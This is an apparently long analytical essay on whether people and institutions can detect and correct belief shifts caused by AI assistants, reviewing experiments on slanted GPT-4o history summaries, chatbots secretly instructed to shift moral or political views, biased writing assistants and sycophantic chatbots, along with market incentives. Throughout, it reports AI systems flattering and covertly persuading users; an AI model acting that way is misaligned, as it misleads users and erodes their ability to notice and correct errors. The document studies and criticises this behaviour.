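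Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages such institutions in three ways. It weakens expertise, because people who hand skilled work to AI stop practising it. It shortens decision-making by removing the moments when colleagues would have stopped to think or disagree. It isolates people, so they have fewer of the relationships through which members of a profession learn its norms and hold one another to them. In a newsroom, a junior reporter who asks a chatbot instead of her editor whether a story is sound saves the editor time. But without an argument over the story, she doesn't learn what the editor looks for, and the editor doesn't hear her objections.

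Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Schmitz and Bryson to prevent much of this through better design. Public bodies would keep clear lines of human responsibility, and staff would be able to verify that AI systems were working properly. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken such safeguards, and that nobody can resist convenient shortcuts indefinitely. This is plausible for many workplaces, but it doesn't establish their stronger claim that AI substantially harms institutions "even in its most optimal deployments".

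*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), concerns whether institutions will still have a reason to respond to people. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' summary, people could lose collective control as AI gradually takes over work in the economy, culture and government. States have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Countries that depend mainly on oil revenue tend to have weaker democratic accountability, and a state that relied on AI could likewise ignore its citizens. A comparable worry about culture is that people would have less influence on the ideas around them if AI systems produced most of what they read and watched.

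This would weaken one step in the correction chain, the decision to act. A government might know that a widely used assistant was misleading people and have little to lose by doing nothing. But the argument depends on AI replacing human work on a very large scale, whereas a slant in historical summaries requires only that people read them.

### How much of the argument rests on evidence

The claim that AI shifts beliefs gradually and in a shared direction has partial support. People rely on a few similar models, and the GPT-4o experiment found a measurable slant in the model's effects on readers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Padmakumar and He, which found less variety of ideas in language models' writing than in people's. No one has shown that a whole country's opinions have become less varied as a result. A similar earlier fear, that algorithms would seal people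 into filter bubbles, proved exaggerated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves note that political segregation online is modest compared with that in people's face-to-face networks.

Investigators and critics use the same AI systems as everyone else. Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a reply to Hartzog and Silbey and disclosed that Anthropic's Claude helped draft it. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, joked about this but thought Perlman had raised his central objection skilfully. So a critic can use AI without losing the ability to criticise. The pessimists' argument also requires that using AI makes people worse at noticing errors over time.

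The best evidence for that claim concerns individuals. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI help gave up more readily and did worse when they then worked alone. Randomisation matters because earlier evidence came largely from surveys and interviews, which can't show whether AI use weakened people's skills or people with weaker skills used AI more. Still, these trials don't show what happens to a historian over twenty years of practice. She might also catch more errors with AI than she ever caught alone, and her weaker unaided skill would then matter little in general but a great deal when she needed to check the AI itself.

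The claim that each loss makes the next harder to detect is mostly conjecture. Even *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which presents its trials as support for the idea of gradual disempowerment, says there is little empirical evidence about how a "boiling frog" scenario would unfold. To observe compounding, researchers would have to follow the same people or institutions for years and show that early losses caused later ones. Measured damage to particular institutions would show that correction had weakened, but not that this caused further weakening.

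Perlman objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his reply, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, he argues that they seem to compare it with courts, universities and newspapers that work as they should. Real institutions often don't. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI help and no help. Likewise, a local newspaper with nobody free to read court records might find more errors with an unreliable AI tool than without one.

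Horwitz adds that much of the decline came before AI. He cites a 2020 revolt by *New York Times* reporters against the paper's opinion editor, before ChatGPT existed, as a sign that people had already stopped respecting institutional roles. In his view, AI may be speeding up that decline.

These criticisms refute the claim that AI is a "death sentence" for institutions. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time" and that removing AI wouldn't necessarily repair them. The narrower argument holds even if institutions were already weak, because it claims only that they correct errors less well with AI than they would have without it. An institution already in decline may also be less able to absorb further damage. But the earlier decline makes AI's effect harder to measure. If a newspaper misses more errors in 2026 than in 2020, the cause may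 be that it has fewer reporters.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that better-trained models would not fully solve the problem. They agree that less sycophantic models would do less to harden people's beliefs, and that models that refuse to impersonate people would prevent the crudest deceptions. But even a perfectly behaved model, they say, makes it easy to flood an agency with comments. They are also less encouraged than optimists by OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o, because OpenAI removed much of the flattery but the training incentives behind it remained.

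Optimists expect societies to adapt to AI without central planning, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that history gives this view some support. They reply that institutions may now have years instead of decades to adjust, and that AI may damage their ability to adjust. In making the second point, they assume what the optimists dispute, which is that AI is weakening correction. If it is, past adaptation is a poor guide.

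Their own draft gives an example of successful adaptation. When adverts impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan in 2024, the government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in online groups. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, and a law based on them passed with support from several parties. Impersonation adverts fell by 94% within a year. Taiwan completed most of the correction chain quickly, with AI's help. But the adverts were easier to recognise as a problem than a latent slant, because the people they impersonated could complain.

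The pessimistic argument can become impossible to refute if its proponents treat any flaws people find as evidence that AI is harmful, and a failure to find flaws as evidence that people have lost the ability to look. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether people detect errors the researchers already know about. A journal could insert mistakes into manuscripts, some that popular models tend to miss and some that they usually catch, and randomly assign referees to work with or without AI. If the referees using AI caught at least as many mistakes of each kind, that would count against the claim that reliance on AI makes checkers worse, though testing for a gradual loss would take repeated trials over several years.

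## Whether people notice that an AI has shifted their beliefs

Someone who asks an assistant about the Seattle strike usually isn't looking for mistakes, as a referee checking a manuscript would be. If ordinary users could still tell when an answer had shifted their opinions, their complaints would be enough to start the correction chain. Experiments suggest that most people can't tell, but few researchers have asked participants directly, and those who did used assistants they had deliberately made one-sided.

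The experiment by Shu and colleagues shows how easily a reader could miss the change. Its 1,912 participants read about the Seattle strike and the 1968 protests by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of students who wanted universities to teach the history of minorities. The researchers randomly gave each person either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three GPT-4o versions, with a default, liberal or conservative framing. After each account, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), their answers averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default GPT-4o text, 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative one.

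Participants gave their opinions only after reading the accounts, so they had no earlier answer to compare with, and the shift of a tenth of a point appears only as a difference between group averages. Shu and colleagues report no measure of whether readers thought the accounts were slanted, so their result doesn't show that people fail to notice the influence.

The evidence that the default text affected readers is also weaker than the evidence that the text leaned liberal. The effect was statistically significant across the whole sample, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect in each group. The deliberately liberal version had an effect in all three groups. Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe many similar events, including anti-union protests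 and race riots, and its default accounts of those tended to have a liberal framing too.

### A chatbot that argued about morals

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes bolder claims about both awareness and duration, based on a much smaller study of 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants each rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the situation again. In half of the rounds, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other half, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

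Forty-seven participants answered again two weeks later. Among them, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 right after it, and 6.81 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues estimate the initial drop at about 0.8 standard deviations, several times the effect of the default history summaries. Only 26 participants had low ratings for the chatbot to raise, and their average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and 4.67 at the follow-up. Average ratings in the control rounds barely changed.

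Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their own supplementary analysis gives a reason to doubt this. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer the same question twice (regression to the mean). The control group's average may not show this drift, because high ratings moving down cancel out low ratings moving up.

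Separating high control ratings from low ones revealed no such drift over five minutes, which supports the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the difference between them shrank. Some of the chatbot's influence may well have lasted, but the comparison doesn't show it strengthening. The control conversations also weren't about the moral situations, so part of the change could come from discussing a situation for five minutes with anyone.

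The evidence about awareness is indirect. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the influence. But a person may notice that a chatbot is making excuses for the manager and still like it just as much. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

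### What people say about a biased writing assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did ask people whether an assistant seemed biased. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, they had 1,506 Americans write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences. It had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

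In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. Only 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with their existing views, compared with 30% when it disagreed. Even when it disagreed, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Between a fifth and a third of participants thought that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

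"Balanced and reasonable" combines two judgements, so some people may have seen that the suggestions were one-sided but found them reasonable. Still, the gap between 10% and 30% suggests that people detect a slant partly by disagreeing with it. If so, readers who already sympathise with strikers would be the least likely to complain about a sympathetic account of 1919, and readers with no opinion about 1919 would have little to disagree with.

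People may also misremember what they used to think. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because stating a view can make people stick to it. They asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and those answers also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have started with similar views. The most likely explanation is that using the assistant changed what people remembered believing. Someone who checked for influence by comparing her present view with the one she remembered would then underestimate the change.

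Williams-Ceci and colleagues' *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), a larger study from the same line of research, covered issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. On a five-point scale, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who didn't. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

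The shift also occurred in people who accepted none of the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues had proposed that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so that someone who lets an assistant write "social media builds community" comes to think she believes it. That can't fully explain the shift if merely seeing the suggestion is enough to cause it.

Both writing studies used a strongly biased assistant. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side, because Jakesch and colleagues wanted to test how far such a tool could shift people's opinions. An accidental slant would usually be weaker, so it would probably shift opinion less, but fewer people would notice it.

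### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). The warnings may have had no effect, or one too small to detect.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning reduced how much a chatbot changed people's political opinions. The 3,208 American participants discussed political topics with a chatbot that argued against their starting opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if they began near the middle. Some of them first read a few sentences saying that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in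 opinion by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), a modest reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in September.

The difference between the two results may come from the task. People can easily tell when a chatbot is arguing against their opinion, so those who expect persuasion know what to resist. An autocomplete tool finishes their own sentences, which gives them less to argue with. The wording of the warnings may matter too. Science News describes one unsuccessful warning as similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, but someone looking for mistakes won't find any in a slanted summary whose facts are all correct. Naaman says his team also told people the AI would be biased, though, so wording probably doesn't explain everything.

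Participants who read a warning may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist, and reported less change than they felt. But their general trust in AI hardly fell, which suggests they weren't just expressing a broad suspicion of it.

Warnings are hard to use against a latent slant because nobody knows when to issue them. A developer could attach a general notice to every answer. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning once, just before a single conversation, so the result doesn't show whether people would still heed a notice after seeing it a hundred times.

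### How agreement produces unearned confidence

A slanted history summary pushes all its readers in one direction, while sycophancy can push each user further towards what she already thought. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that sycophancy would mislead even a perfectly rational user with no wish to be proved right.

Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. She has seen 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely: rule A, "even numbers that go up by two", and rule B, "any three even numbers". Rule B is correct. For simplicity, suppose that 100 sets fit rule B and that 10 of these also fit rule A. She tells a chatbot that she suspects rule A, and it offers 8-10-12 to match her guess.

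If rule A were true, a randomly chosen set would be 8-10-12 one time in 10. If rule B were true, it would be 8-10-12 only one time in 100. Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

odds of A against B = (1/10) ÷ (1/100) = 10 to 1

Her confidence in rule A rises from 50% to 91%. Another example chosen this way raises it to 99%. Both examples fit the true rule, and her arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot drew them from the true rule, when it chose them to fit her guess. If she knew how it chose them, she would learn nothing from 8-10-12, because the chatbot would have offered something like it whichever rule was true.

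An unbiased chatbot would draw at random from all 100 sets. Nine times out of ten it would show her a set that rule A forbids, such as 2-8-14, and she would drop rule A immediately. Batista and Griffiths show that, with enough unbiased examples, a Bayesian user ends up with the hypothesis that best matches the true process. If the chatbot instead shows her examples that fit her first guess, she becomes more and more certain of that guess, which she made before the chatbot contributed anything.

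Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't move at all. If *h* is any hypothesis, *d₀* the evidence a user starts with and *d₁* the chatbot's example, then on average

*p*(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*) = *p*(*h* | *d₀*)

Suppose 100 users each think the two rules equally likely, and 50 suggest rule A to the chatbot while the other 50 suggest rule B. The first 50 all become 91% confident in rule A. About five of the others get a set that also fits rule A, and they become 91% confident in it too. The remaining 45 get sets that don't fit it, so their confidence in it drops to zero. Average confidence in rule A is still 50% (55 people at 91% and 45 at zero).

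This result depends on users offering guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, which real people may not do. But it shows a weakness in the usual way of measuring changes in opinion. A pollster who tracked only the average would see no change, even though everyone had become more certain and more than half were wrong. To detect the shift, she would have to ask people how sure they were or look at how widely their answers spread.

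To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Players saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind them and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave players a new set of numbers, which it chose differently for different groups.

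| How the chatbot chose new numbers | Players who found the rule | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised the players' thinking but had no instructions about the numbers, and 11.8% of this group found the rule.

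The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one that Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm people's guesses. But the evidence is stronger for effects on confidence than for effects on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be due to chance, and the comparison of the ordinary chatbot with random numbers wasn't one of the main tests that Batista and Griffiths had planned. Players given random numbers also dropped out more often, with 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The number puzzles also carried low stakes, and the typical player spent about five minutes on the study. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) provides some support from more practical work. When novices solved problems with a chatbot, a less sycophantic version turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral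 or correct ones.

Rising confidence matters for correction because people usually check their beliefs when they doubt them. When random numbers contradicted the players' guesses, their confidence fell by more than half the scale, and outside a game they would have had good reason to look further. A user of the ordinary chatbot feels slightly surer than before, so she has less reason to ask a colleague or open a book. She may also discount a colleague who disagrees. Every player's game ended after three rounds, so there is no way to tell whether the more confident players would have checked less. But Batista and Griffiths cite earlier work in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, a preference that also affects which models sell.

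A change in confidence is easy to overlook because people can become more or less sure of a belief without changing sides. Somebody who moves from 60% to 80% sure would probably say her opinion hadn't changed. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people mark their belief in various statements on a slider before and after reading an AI's response, and counted changes of side separately from changes in strength. Very confident responses shifted the strength of people's beliefs but led fewer people to change sides than moderately confident responses did.

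Wu and colleagues also found that participants sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. The AI's responses were short and took a definite position. A lean that comes only from what a summary includes and leaves out should be harder to identify.

### Whether small shifts last and add up

In Guingrich and colleagues' account of belief offloading, a person can depend on an AI for a lasting belief and still feel that she made up her own mind, because dependence concerns where the belief came from, not whether she is aware of its source.

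Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and is told to try Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there, and other people, and eventually she herself, come to see her as rather posh, although she might have chosen the cheaper Aldi based on her own values. She never feels that anyone has persuaded her. The researchers add that changing a central belief, one with strong links to many others, should have wider effects than changing an isolated one.

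The experiments are good evidence that an AI's wording can change beliefs, but they provide much less evidence about whether the changes last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with chatbots that tried to change their political opinions. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), by contrast, the effects of a single chatbot conversation didn't last. Both studies used conversations meant to persuade, so the effects of an accidental slant could last for a different length of time.

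Even a reliable measurement of how much of a shift remains after one month wouldn't show whether small shifts add up, because that also depends on what happens to the remainder afterward. Suppose that each slanted answer moves a user by 0.14 standard deviations, that she gets one a month on related subjects, and that 40% of each shift remains after a month. If the remainder keeps shrinking at that rate, her total shift never exceeds 0.14 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.23. But if the 40% that survives the first month is permanent, the total reaches about 0.76 after a year.

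Repeated answers also don't necessarily have equal effects. The fifth sympathetic account of a strike may change a reader's view little because she has already heard the arguments, but it may have more effect if she has come to trust the assistant. Over several sessions in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. This finding doesn't establish whether growing trust makes later answers more persuasive.

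Repeated exposure to a biased AI can increase people's bias within a single task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. After each judgement, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased. Judging faces hundreds of times in succession is very different from asking an AI about strikes once a month while also reading newspapers and talking to friends.

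Teng and colleagues extrapolate from a single session when they warn of large cumulative changes. Several of the experiments also used paid participants, which could bias the results in either direction. Paid participants may read more carefully, which would exaggerate the effect, but they also have no history with the chatbot. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for two years might be easier to influence, or might know its tendencies well enough to discount them.

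To show that small shifts in belief add up, researchers would have to vary how long people are exposed to a slanted assistant. They could give one group the slanted assistant for six months, another group the same assistant for one month, and a third group a balanced version throughout. If the shifts do add up, the gap from the balanced group should grow with exposure and still be there some weeks after everyone has switched to the balanced version. The researchers would need to record people's beliefs and confidence before the study starts, since their memories of their earlier views may shift too. They should also ask at intervals whether the assistant seems to lean, because people might notice a slant after long use that they miss in five minutes.

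*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) already uses parts of this design. In its trial, 1,400 American adults used a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations over three weeks on topics they chose from a list, and the researchers tracked outcomes such as whether participants came to prefer AI to humans for personal advice. But none of the experiments on slanted summaries, biased writing assistants or moral conversations exposed people to the AI repeatedly over months.

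Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 800 people in each. For a difference of 0.02, they need about 39,000 in each, or somewhat fewer if they measure beliefs beforehand. Few universities could pay that many people for six months, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users could. The developer could also avoid exposing anyone to an artificial slant by giving a random share of volunteers a version it had worked to balance, leaving the rest with the ordinary product, and surveying both groups about their beliefs.

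## Whether competition and user choice punish misleading models

A developer that ran such a trial and found a slant in its assistant would still need a reason to fix it. Competition provides one if customers leave misleading models for better ones. For that to happen, a better rival must exist, customers must recognize that it is better, and switching must be easy. Switching usually is easy, although someone who moves may lose months of saved conversations. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

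### Which answers a customer can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as a dress, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as tinned tuna, which she can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after use, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she has no reason to avoid a surgeon who operates needlessly.

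Computer code is mostly an experience good, because a crash exposes the mistake within minutes, though a security hole in a working program can go unnoticed for years. Medical advice is often a credence good. Someone whose cough clears up after she follows a chatbot's advice can't tell whether the advice helped, since most coughs clear up anyway.

A reader can easily check the date an assistant gives for the Seattle strike. But to judge whether its account of the strike is balanced, she would need to know the wider record, which is what she asked it to summarise. Misleading political answers are even harder to recognise. A voter who is misled about whether minimum wages reduce employment will probably never suffer for it, because her vote is very unlikely to change the policy.

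Customers who can't judge accuracy have to choose by other qualities, such as speed, tone and whether the answer agrees with them. They also notice immediate benefits more easily than delayed harms. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, for example, describes trials in which AI improved people's results straight away, and the harm appeared only when they had to work without it.

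### Whether users prefer a model that agrees with them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

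People who talked with the agreeable version rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The preprint also reports that participants called the two versions objective or fair about equally often, so they apparently couldn't tell when they were being flattered. Advice about a quarrel is a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even after use.

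Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in politics. Their 3,285 participants had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones more often. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that in the first experiment the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while ordinary GPT-4o didn't significantly increase extremity.

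The third experiment tested the effects of validation and one-sided facts separately. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A developer might therefore be able to keep the friendly manner that customers like while giving them facts from both sides. The research was still a preprint without peer review in January 2026 (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

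In both sets of experiments, the main alternative to the flattering chatbot was one instructed to disagree. Hardly anyone sells such a product, and people can dislike constant contradiction without wanting flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because users often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a study, separate from its three-week trial, in which 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say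 it gave the most useful advice. The researchers had used a second AI pass to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so it may have seemed colder than an ordinary assistant.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model with no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" version put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. On average, participants rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. Neither sycophantic version's ratings differed significantly from the ordinary model's.

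In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Participants never saw this test, so they didn't knowingly choose the less reliable model. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the objective version expressed it.

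*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that customers don't want unlimited flattery. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, participants talked with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weak.

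| Experiment | What the sycophantic chatbot competed with | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that said the user was wrong | The sycophantic one |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chatbot that challenged the user's views | The sycophantic one |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | The sycophantic one (54.6%) |
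| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary and an objective chatbot | The sycophantic and ordinary ones over the objective one on respect and satisfaction |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | The ordinary one |

These results are compatible if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, users like about as much agreement as today's models already give them. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Replies to opening messages can't show how a model behaves late in a long conversation, but the finding is evidence against the idea that competition is driving developers to make their models more and more flattering.

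Competition won't necessarily reduce existing sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, a developer that switched from the ordinary model to the objective one would have lost about 0.6 points of satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

How much this matters depends on how much harm ordinary models do. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, compared with no advice, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% expected it to push people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the benefit, so a less sycophantic one might have helped more, but the experiment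 didn't include one.

### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, customers pressed OpenAI to bring back a model that critics had long accused of flattery. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, presenting the new model as less sycophantic. Users protested on Reddit and X. Many found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. On 8 August OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it later made GPT-5 warmer.

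The protesters also complained about the lack of warning from OpenAI, the disruption to their work, and GPT-5's technical problems at launch. They were probably a small minority. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, although free users could not choose it. A small group with strong feelings got the decision reversed quickly, while people who might have benefited from a less flattering assistant had little reason to campaign for one.

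Developers' own data also show users approving of questionable behaviour by models. Users in OpenAI's tests had favoured the flattering GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025, and users of Anthropic's Claude rated some potentially harmful conversations more highly than other conversations.

People who notice flattery don't necessarily object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% expressed serious concern and about 10% were positive. Some users valued the chatbot as a form of therapy. Only 1.3% said sycophancy had damaged their trust in it.

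### What a second assistant would reveal

A user can check one AI assistant's answer against another's, but this exposes a mistake only if the second assistant doesn't make the same one.

Suppose two assistants each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about one question, so the second assistant will contradict about nine of the first one's ten errors. If they share six errors, it will contradict only four. Shared errors also make agreement between the assistants weaker evidence that an answer is right. About 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong if their errors are independent, compared with 6.5% if they share six errors, which is not much better than the 10% error rate of one assistant alone.

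Researchers have repeatedly found that models share errors:

- *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got 160 questions wrong. If they had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% would have agreed on the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, which implies an average of about 61%.
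- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same developer or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.
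- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether something would happen. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly.

The forecasting figures probably overstate how alike the models are. They measure error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every question. The evidence from wrong multiple-choice answers is more convincing, because models with unrelated weaknesses would usually choose different wrong answers, although some of the unanimous "errors" on MMLU-Pro may be mistakes in the answer key.

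None of these studies measured slant. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that models may share errors because their training data overlaps and they are trained on human feedback in similar ways, and both could also produce a shared slant. If training on feedback does, competition would contribute to that slant, since developers that train their models to please similar users may end up with similar models.

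The market is also concentrated, with ChatGPT and Gemini each reaching around a billion people. The Argument notes that only the largest companies and governments can obtain the hardware to run a leading model. Older models can now run on a single workstation, so a small company can offer an assistant without owning a data centre. But if it builds the assistant on a large company's model, customers who switch from that company's own assistant may get the same errors.

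Models with different politics would make errors easier to expose, since anyone who compared their answers would see where they differ. But most users don't compare answers, and might choose the assistant that agrees with them.

Two assistants with opposite slants might each have 100 users, half of whom agree with their assistant's slant. If people notice bias as often as they did in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment, 15 of the 50 who disagree with each assistant will notice its slant, but only 5 of the 50 who agree will. If those 15 switch to the other assistant, each company loses 15 customers and gains 15. Neither has a commercial reason to change, and each now has fewer customers who are likely to complain. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where a firm loses its most useful critics when the customers who care most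 about quality leave.

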